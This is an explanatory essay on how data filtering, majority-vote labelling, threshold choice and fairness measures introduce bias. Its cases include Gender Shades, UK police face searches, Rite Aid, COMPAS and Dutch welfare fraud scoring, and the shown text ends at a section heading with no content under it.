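Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a page the score *r* / (*r* + *c*), where *r* is the frequency of that type of page in the reference set and *c* is its frequency in the crawl. Suppose personal blog posts make up 2% of the reference set and 8% of the crawl, while legal commentary makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.25% of the crawl. Blog posts score 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2 and legal commentary scores 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, even though the reference set contains twice as many blog posts. For a given share of the reference set, a type of page scores lower the more common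 it is in the crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained on the highest-scoring pages did better on standard tests but often became worse at predicting the reference set. They conclude that "quality" in this sense is closer to similarity of style or subject.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) call filtering training text for quality a value judgement and measure whose writing it favours. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The schools are not a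 random sample, because they all used the same website template. The filter's scores also did not match other measures of quality, such as factuality ratings of news sources or literary prizes.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Newer filters often use an AI model's ratings to define quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset, curators had a Llama model from Meta score sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, used another language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages passed the usual threshold of 3 only after rewriting. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the AI labeller did. The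 researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller.

Dialect still affects what filters keep. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so a formal reference set does not always have this effect. They found African American English in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which has one of the strictest filters, compared with 0.18% in a lightly filtered collection.

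The C4 word list has also remained in use, and it affects which people are mentioned in the training data as well as whose writing is included. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on sentences that mention real people. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Two quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, but they were poor at finding harmful text. The one based on pages shared on Reddit discarded 45% of sentences, yet kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

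Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found that the list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so the rates for ordinary web text would be much lower. Two raters then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The share for filtering in general is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The filters also missed much of the private information in the text.

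Curators have a good practical reason to filter when computing power is limited, because a model then learns more from a well-chosen sample than from a random one. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, show that this advantage can disappear. They trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Large models that trained for long enough did best on the unfiltered sample. But they predict that, for the whole archive, a model would need about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations of training before unfiltered data worked best. Developers with less computing power still have to decide how much performance they would give up to keep more people's writing.

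Curators' choice of what to keep also depends on how they measure performance. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that training models on images with only English captions improved their scores on tests centred on the West, but made them worse for under-represented social and economic groups. A curator who looked only at the test scores would have kept the filter. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on English improved models even when curators used it to select text in other languages, but better test scores do not show that speakers of those languages would have chosen the same pages.

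Outsiders can rarely check these choices in commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers now describe their filters only in general terms, if at all.

### Which groups appear in the data

Someone also has to choose the categories used to describe people in a dataset. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 44 datasets for fairness research, nearly 60% of them from the United States. When the accompanying software prepares data for methods that accept only two groups, it merges everyone into a majority and a minority by default. The paper describes this default as a starting point that users can change.

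Merging minority groups into one category can hide the people whom a system treats worst. Suppose a system makes errors for 5% of the majority, 5% of a minority group of 900 people, and 45% of another minority group of 100. Merging the two minority groups gives an error rate of 9% (90 errors among 1,000 people), which looks only modestly worse than the majority's 5%.

### Who labels, and who wins the vote

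Developers often treat labels as "ground truth" and judge a model by how well it reproduces them. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, object that labels can be subjective. Labels on offensive language are especially subjective, because the same word can be an insult or a greeting depending on who says it to whom.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed how raters' judgements of language end up in a model. In several widely used sets of labelled tweets, raters had called tweets in African American English toxic more often than other tweets. Models trained on those labels repeated the pattern. One flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English. In an experiment, the researchers told some raters a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race,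 and these raters were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. The tweets were the same, so the original labels depended partly on how the curators had set the task.

When raters disagree, curators commonly keep the majority's answer. Suppose 20% of possible raters recognise a tweet as friendly teasing and the other 80% find it offensive. A curator picks five raters independently and needs three votes for "friendly":

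- Exactly three of the five say "friendly" with probability 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%.
- Exactly four do with probability 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%.
- All five do with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.03%.

When five raters choose a label by majority vote, a view held by one person in five wins only about 5.8% of the time. At least one of the five raters will hold that view 67% of the time, so in most votes the curator collects the minority view and then discards it. Hiring more raters makes this worse, since with eleven raters the same view wins only 1.2% of the time.

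Majority voting makes sense when there is a right answer and raters make occasional, unrelated mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. It works badly when the minority knows something the majority does not. The calculation also assumes that raters are independent. If a curator hires all five from one town or one online group, they may tend to vote the same way, and the minority view could win much more or much less often than calculated.

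Raters recruited from the affected group do not always agree. The three native speakers in the study by Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a text contained features of African American English, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). But their kappa was only 0.19 on whether a language model should produce such a text, and −0.02 on whether the text reinforced a stereotype. The two raters employed by Stranisci and colleagues gave good reasons for opposite decisions in similar cases. They would have removed 41 sentences because these treated sex workers as commodities, and kept 22 others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

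A curator can keep every rating instead of choosing a single label, so that the model learns that 20% of raters found the tweet friendly. But a moderation system still has to delete the tweet or leave it up, so someone must decide whether a 20% minority is enough to keep it. The same problem arises when raters' preferences shape a chatbot's answers.

### Gender Shades

Some failures happen simply because the data leaves people out. The classic case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They found that about 80% of the faces in one standard test set, and 86% in another, had lighter skin. A company's software could get an excellent score on either set while misclassifying many people with darker skin.

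They therefore built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and compared results for the four combinations of gender and lighter or darker skin. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. In 2019 a retest by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing*, found large improvements.

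| Company | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 study | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 study | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Microsoft said that it had expanded its training data and collected new images with skin tone, gender and age in mind. It had also improved the classifier, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement. Amazon's system, which the first study had not tested, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women in the second. These figures are for gender classification, not for the face matching that police use.

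### What more representative data can repair

*Gender Shades* is the best evidence for LeCun's view that biased systems come from biased data. The software's training data probably included too few darker-skinned women, there was little dispute about the correct labels, and the companies cut the errors within about a year. More varied data should help in similar cases, such as a speech recogniser trained on few recordings of a particular accent.

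Collecting more text does much less about filters. A word list that deletes 42% of pages in African American English will still delete 42% if curators collect twice as many. A quality classifier can cancel part of the gain. In the earlier example, blog posts made up 8% of the crawl and scored 0.2. If curators double that share to 16% without changing the reference set, the score falls to 2 / (2 + 16), or about 0.11. To raise it, curators would have to add blog posts to the reference set, which means changing their judgement of what good writing is.

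More text can also mean more bad imitations. Deas and colleagues' raters thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did contain features of African American English were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies that used the dialect on their social media accounts. The raters also judged that about a quarter of the texts they assessed reinforced stereotypes. A model trained on more text like this could learn to reproduce a caricature of the dialect. Natural conversation would be a better source, but little of it is online, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without consent could put speakers' privacy at risk.

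A more representative group of raters helps only a little if the majority still decides the label. Even if curators doubled the share of raters who recognise the tweet as friendly, from 20% to 40%, those raters would form a majority on only 32% of five-person panels.

Adding more photographs to the training data cannot correct a poor choice of categories. The products tested in *Gender Shades* classified every face as male or female, so they would misclassify a non-binary person no matter how many faces the training data included.

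## Setting thresholds and choosing a fairness measure

Once a model is trained, someone has to set its threshold. In the tutoring example, the best threshold depended on how much harm a false positive did. Decision theory gives a formula for how the best threshold depends on that harm, provided the score is a calibrated probability. A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the pupils given a 30% chance of failing do fail.

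### The cost of each mistake

Let *q* be the probability that a pupil will fail without tutoring. Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false positive (tutoring a pupil who would have passed without it) and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative (not tutoring a pupil who fails). Correct decisions have zero cost.

- Tutoring the pupil is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>.
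- Leaving the pupil out is a mistake with probability *q*, so its expected cost is *q* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>.

Tutoring is the cheaper choice when *q* × *C*<sub>FN</sub> is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Rearranging gives the rule:

act when *q* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If a miss is nine times worse, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the school should tutor many pupils who would probably have passed anyway. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. That ratio would put the threshold for a conviction at 10 / (10 + 1), or about 0.91.

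The formula also gives the value judgement implied by a threshold. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.8 treats a false positive as four times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone discussed how bad each mistake is. Common machine-learning software uses 0.5 by default, so a developer who never changes it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

The rule does not determine how serious each error is, and adding up the losses can hide who bears them. A wasted hour of tutoring uses up the school's resources, while a failed exam harms the pupil. The rule also assumes that there is room for everyone above the threshold. When places are limited, as in the hospital programme, the cut-off depends largely on the budget.

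### Why a face-match score is different

The products tested in *Gender Shades* classified people by gender, but police mostly use software that compares one face with many others. Its scores measure how similar two images are. They are not probabilities, though a score such as 0.8 can easily be mistaken for one. The software that the British government has chosen as a replacement produced scores from 1,077 to 18,922 in tests, which are clearly not probabilities.

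The chance that a match is correct also depends on how many of the people searched for are in the database. Suppose that, at a given threshold, the software finds the right person in 99% of searches for people in the database and returns a wrong person in 2.7% of searches for people who are not. If police search for 1,000 people and 500 are in the database, they get about 495 correct matches and 14 false ones, so 97% of the matches are correct. If only 20 are in it, they get about 20 correct matches and 26 false ones, so fewer than half are correct. Police therefore cannot put a match score into the cost rule. They have to test how many errors each threshold produces and then decide which errors they can accept.

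### The Police National Database

British police made that decision twice within about a month, with opposite results. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against about 19 million custody images, which are photographs police take of people they detain. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software lists the most similar custody images. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match.

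In March 2024, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, received draft findings of possible bias, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under, according to internal documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%.

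Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. The council acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias", but described a significant loss of operational effectiveness. The public learned of the bias only in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had found out roughly a week earlier. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointing not to have been told sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

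#### What the tests found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the tests behind these decisions. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search about 180,000 real custody images, which were divided equally by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. The database also held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914. The false positive identification rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned a match, which was necessarily wrong.

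| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

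At 0.80, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false positives among Black people were women. The 9.9% figure comes from 60 Black women and could be several points off, but the difference between Black women and Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

The testers chose a threshold of 0.80 for their detailed comparison because the differences there were large enough to measure. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces use. But the Home Office has said that at the police's threshold, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below. If the Home Office's statement is accurate, forces probably use a threshold at which at least a tenth of searches for Black women who are not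 in the database return somebody else.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the software then found only 83% of Black men, compared with 99% of Asian men. A miss may leave a victim's case unsolved, but it does little harm to the person in the photograph. A false positive puts someone from the database on a list of possible suspects, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the photograph.

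#### Were the police right to lower it again?

The share of the forces' searches that produced a result fell from 56% to 14%, a drop of three-quarters. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. Perhaps most of the results the forces lost were wrong. Or correct matches may score lower on blurred CCTV stills than on the laboratory's clear photographs, in which case the higher threshold discarded many good leads. Police would need to know how many of the lost matches were correct before they could judge how much they lose by using the stricter setting.

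The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. If they always did so properly, a false positive would waste little more than an officer's time. Missing a rapist would be far worse, so the cost rule would give a low threshold. Police chiefs' documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, although nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The laboratory did not test whether human checks remove the bias.

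The Home Office also described the bias as occurring in "a limited set of circumstances". The laboratory found that the mix of people whom police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does. But its own calculations show that the bias would still matter. If the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested, and none of them were in the database, Black women would be about 1% of searches but 9% of the top matches at a threshold of 0.70, while white men would be 69% of searches and 29% of those matches.

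Inspectors have since found that the human checks are unreliable. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate. Forces ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Some officers relied on matches they had not checked sufficiently. Forces did not always record their searches, and they kept custody images they should have deleted. The 74% figure suggests forces have not gone back to the stricter threshold, though it may also cover searches of other databases. The minister had asked the inspectors to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, which is hard to establish when the records are incomplete.

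#### The replacement

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a much better result for the software that will replace the current system. With the same volunteers and any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned no matches for those who were not. Every group's error rate was therefore zero at these thresholds, so accuracy and equal treatment did not conflict.

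The differences return outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, false positive rates were 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but the differences between ethnic groups could be due to chance because there were so few volunteers. At 7,727, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. Blurred photographs could also shift the scores, so a threshold that was perfect in the laboratory may not work as well for CCTV. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test lets the police decide on later changes to the settings, as "a matter of operational policy". Forces that wanted more leads could therefore ask for a lower threshold again.

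In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the government called the new algorithm "without bias" and said forces could start using it in 2027, having earlier expected to introduce it in 2026. It also promised mandatory independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends these plans to other public bodies.

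William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics. He welcomed the plans but asked, in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), who would decide whether a particular use is acceptable and how national standards would emerge. The data protection regulator has audited five police forces. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that they complied less well with data protection law when searching stored images than when using live cameras.

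### Rite Aid

Police have procedures for checking a match. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid sent matches straight to shop staff, according to a December 2023 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Between 2012 and 2020, hundreds of Rite Aid stores used face recognition to look for people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Rite Aid built a watchlist of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality stills from security cameras or staff phones. When a camera picked up a similar face, staff received an alert on their phones, usually without the match score.

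The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false positives. In one five-day period, a single watchlist image triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Staff followed customers, told them to leave, called the police, and accused people of theft in front of friends or relatives. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False positives were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian areas than in mostly white ones.

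Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms in a shop, because so few customers are on the watchlist. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visits, 5 of them by people on the list. If the system catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, staff receive 4 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. Staff who do not know this may treat every alert as proof that the customer is on the list.

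The same alerts also harmed customers' privacy. Customers collecting a prescription did not know that the shop was comparing their faces with a watchlist, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid told its staff not to reveal it. A false alert could then lead staff to accuse a customer in public. A better threshold would have reduced the accusations, but the system would still have scanned everyone who walked in. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, which no court tested, and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores.

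### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about whether equal error rates are the right measure of fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

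| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, emphasised the last row and answered that a given score meant much the same for a defendant of either race. Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica was in effect asking for equalised odds, which means equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Northpointe was defending a form of calibration, in which a score or flag predicts the same thing for every group.

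### Why both cannot be equal

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that shows why the two demands conflict:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, here the share of non-reoffenders flagged and the share of reoffenders missed.
- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who will reoffend.
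- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who will reoffend.

The identity follows from counting people. For example, in a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, 500 people will reoffend and the system flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of everyone flagged, so the system flags 500 people in total, 150 of them wrongly. The FPR is 150 out of the 500 who will not reoffend, or 30%.

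A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 30% and the same PPV and FNR. The system correctly flags 210 of the 300 who will reoffend. It flags 300 people in total, 90 of them wrongly. In this group, 700 people will not reoffend, so the FPR is 90 out of 700, or 12.9%. Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both.

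COMPAS fits this pattern. By the identity, if white defendants had kept their base rate but had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 28%. Most of the gap between the actual rates, 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, is therefore associated with the difference in base rates.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores in 2016. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, a designer has to leave something unequal. For the two groups above, the options include these:

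| What the designer makes equal | What stays unequal (base rate 50% and 30%) |
|---|---|
| PPV at 70%, FNR at 30% | FPR: 30% and 12.9% |
| FPR at 20%, FNR at 30% (equalised odds) | PPV: 78% and 60% |
| PPV at 70%, FPR at 12.9% | FNR: 70% and 30% |

A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge who needs a flag to indicate the same chance of reoffending in every group will want equal PPV. Future victims have reason to care about the false negative rate. Under the last option, the system misses 70% of reoffenders in one group. The identity shows which combinations of these rates are possible, but choosing among them is a value judgement.

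### Ways out of the conflict

Some philosophers deny that there is a real dilemma, because they think unequal error rates need not be unfair. Brian Hedden argued this in 2021 with an example in which each person in two rooms holds a biased coin. A program that knows every coin's exact bias predicts heads whenever heads is more likely than tails. In room A, ten coins land heads 80% of the time and ten land heads 20% of the time. In room B, the figures are 60% and 40%. On average, the program wrongly predicts heads for 2 of the 10 people in room A whose coins land tails, and for 4 of the 10 in room B. The false positive rates are 20% and 40%, even though the program used the best possible information about every person in the same way.

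The example strongly supports the view that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness. It is less helpful in deciding what to do about defendants, because their risks may partly result from poverty or earlier discrimination, whereas nobody wronged the people in room B by giving them their coins.

Error rates can also improve without anyone being treated better. If police start arresting many more low-risk people from one group, the system will correctly give most of them low scores, and that group's false positive rate will fall, even though the defendants who were already wrongly flagged are still flagged. A developer can improve a fairness score in the same way by adding easy cases to the test set.

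But a lender can easily satisfy calibration and still treat people unfairly. Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood have a 20% chance of defaulting on a loan and the other half have a 60% chance. A lender who ignores their individual records can give everyone a score of 40%, which is perfectly calibrated. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 30%, it turns away the lower-risk half because of their neighbours' higher risk.

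Another reply is that the recorded base rates are wrong. COMPAS's critics point out that the data record new arrests and charges, which depend on where police look. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police catch every reoffender in one group and only 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 30%. Because the true rates are equal, the identity would allow all the measures to be equal across the groups at once. But nobody has records of the crimes that police missed, so a designer who adjusts for them has to estimate how uneven the policing was. If the corrected rates still differ, the measures still conflict.

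Better predictions would narrow the gap in false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates for base rates of 50% and 30% are 5% and 2.1%, a gap of about 3 percentage points instead of 17. This is possible when the task is to recognise a clear photograph, as with the replacement face-matching software. Predicting what a person will do over the next two years is much harder. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as untrained people recruited online.

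A designer can also give each group its own threshold to equalise error rates. Under the cost rule, if the scores are calibrated, different thresholds mean that the designer weighs the same mistake differently depending on the person's group. In the United States, setting thresholds explicitly by race would also invite a constitutional challenge. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated in 2017 that equalising false positive rates in the Broward County data, while detaining the same number of people, would increase violent crime by about 7%. Someone who considers wrongful detention a much graver harm might accept that increase, or might prefer to detain fewer people of every race.

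The most practical reply is to make a false positive less harmful. Courts often use risk scores to decide whom to detain before trial, partly because some defendants miss their court dates. In New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21%. If a high score led to a reminder instead of detention, a person flagged by mistake would only get an unnecessary text, though the false positive rates would be as unequal as before.

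## Choosing personal characteristics for welfare fraud scores

A welfare fraud score estimates how likely it is that someone's benefit claim contains a mistake or a lie, and officials use it to decide whom to investigate. A false positive here can do much more harm than an unnecessary text message. In Rotterdam, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, some flagged people had to hand over bank statements. Others had fraud investigators in their homes, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

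The developers of a fraud score choose which facts about a person count towards suspicion. Each extra fact exposes more of that person's private life and may also act as a proxy for ethnicity or sex, so one choice can both invade privacy and introduce bias. Some of the best-documented examples come from the Netherlands.

### From linked records to an investigation

Developers usually build a fraud score in four steps:

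1. They link records from different offices, such as the population register, tax returns and earlier benefit claims.
2. They choose which characteristics in those records the model may use.
3. They use past investigations as labels. A case counts as positive if the investigator found something wrong.
4. They run the model on current claims, and officials investigate the people with the highest scores.

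Linked records can be out of date. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of someone who once had too much money to qualify for benefits but no longer does. If the council has not updated the record, an algorithm may assess the new claim using savings the person no longer has.

Amsterdam, Leiden and other Dutch cities used a "fraud scorecard", more than twenty years old, that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. It was phased out nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports revealed in *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* that several municipalities kept using other software with the same scoring.

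### Officials find errors where they look

Using past investigations as labels can preserve old suspicions. Suppose a city pays benefits to two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 in each group have made an error. Officials have always been more suspicious of group A, so they inspect more of its members, choosing at random within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an error | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
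| Inspections in year 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Errors found in year 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Recorded error rate | 3% | 1% |
| Inspections in year 2, highest scores first | 400 | 0 |
| Errors found in year 2 | 40 | 0 |

If the developer treats everyone without a recorded error as honest, people in group A look three times as risky as people in group B. The city then inspects only group A, so the next set of labels contains no errors from group B. These inspections find 40 errors, no more than officials found without the model.

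A developer can avoid this problem by training only on people whom officials investigated, because 10% of those in each group had made an error. But this works only if officials chose and judged cases in the same way in both groups. If they investigate group A on a hunch and group B only on strong evidence, a larger share of group A's investigations will find no error. The model will then rate group A as lower risk, reversing the old bias. Inspecting a random sample every year would reveal the true rates, though the city would have to investigate people whom nobody suspects.

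### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office, which pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, used a risk model to choose which claims its staff should check. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

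The Dutch data protection authority examined how the tax office had used nationality. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the office kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need for assessing claims. It also used nationality data to look for organised fraud and to classify claims automatically by risk, and the authority found that the data was not necessary for either purpose. The office should have deleted the second nationalities in January 2014, but NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that it still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018.

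In December 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination", as quoted in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The tax office's decision to keep and use a fact it did not need both broke privacy law and produced unequal treatment.

The Dutch tax office received a €3.7 million fine in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which included some of the childcare parents. It had no legal basis for the list and had often entered false information, according to *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a summary from the EDPB, the body that brings together Europe's privacy regulators. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that an internal investigation also found staff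 had instructions to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud, a prejudice in official guidance that did not depend on a model.

Much of the damage came from how families were treated after their claims were selected. Until the country's highest administrative court reinterpreted the law in October 2019, a parent who could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare bill might have to repay the whole year's allowance. Officials also refused payment plans to parents whom they considered grossly at fault, and stopped payments to whole groups of families because they used the same childcare agency. These practices would have ruined families even if officials had selected them at random. Officials used the model to help choose which families to examine, so removing nationality from it would probably have spread the harm more evenly without preventing most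 of it.

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 officials had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for decisions on compensation for losses above €30,000.

### SyRI and the right to private life

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a national system that linked government files to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Ministry officials devised it in 2014 and four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews' *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The law allowed it to combine 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, debts, benefits, fines and health insurance. If a person's combined data matched a risk model, analysts could issue a report naming that person as worth investigating.

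Civil society groups and individual citizens sued, and on 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it found that the legislation did not strike the fair balance Article 8 requires between that aim and the intrusion, because nobody outside the government could check the system.

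The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not verify the government's description of SyRI as a fairly simple comparison of files. The government also had no duty to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data, and residents could not contest a score they did not know about. Because the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, the court also saw a risk that the system would link suspicion to low income or a migration background.

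The judges stopped SyRI because the legislation lacked adequate safeguards. They did not find that it had discriminated against anyone, and they could not find out because the model was secret. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) describes the ruling as an order to stop using SyRI. More exactly, the court declared the legislation non-binding, which removed the system's legal basis (law-report entry annotated by Dommering, 2020, in *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*).

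### What journalists found in Rotterdam

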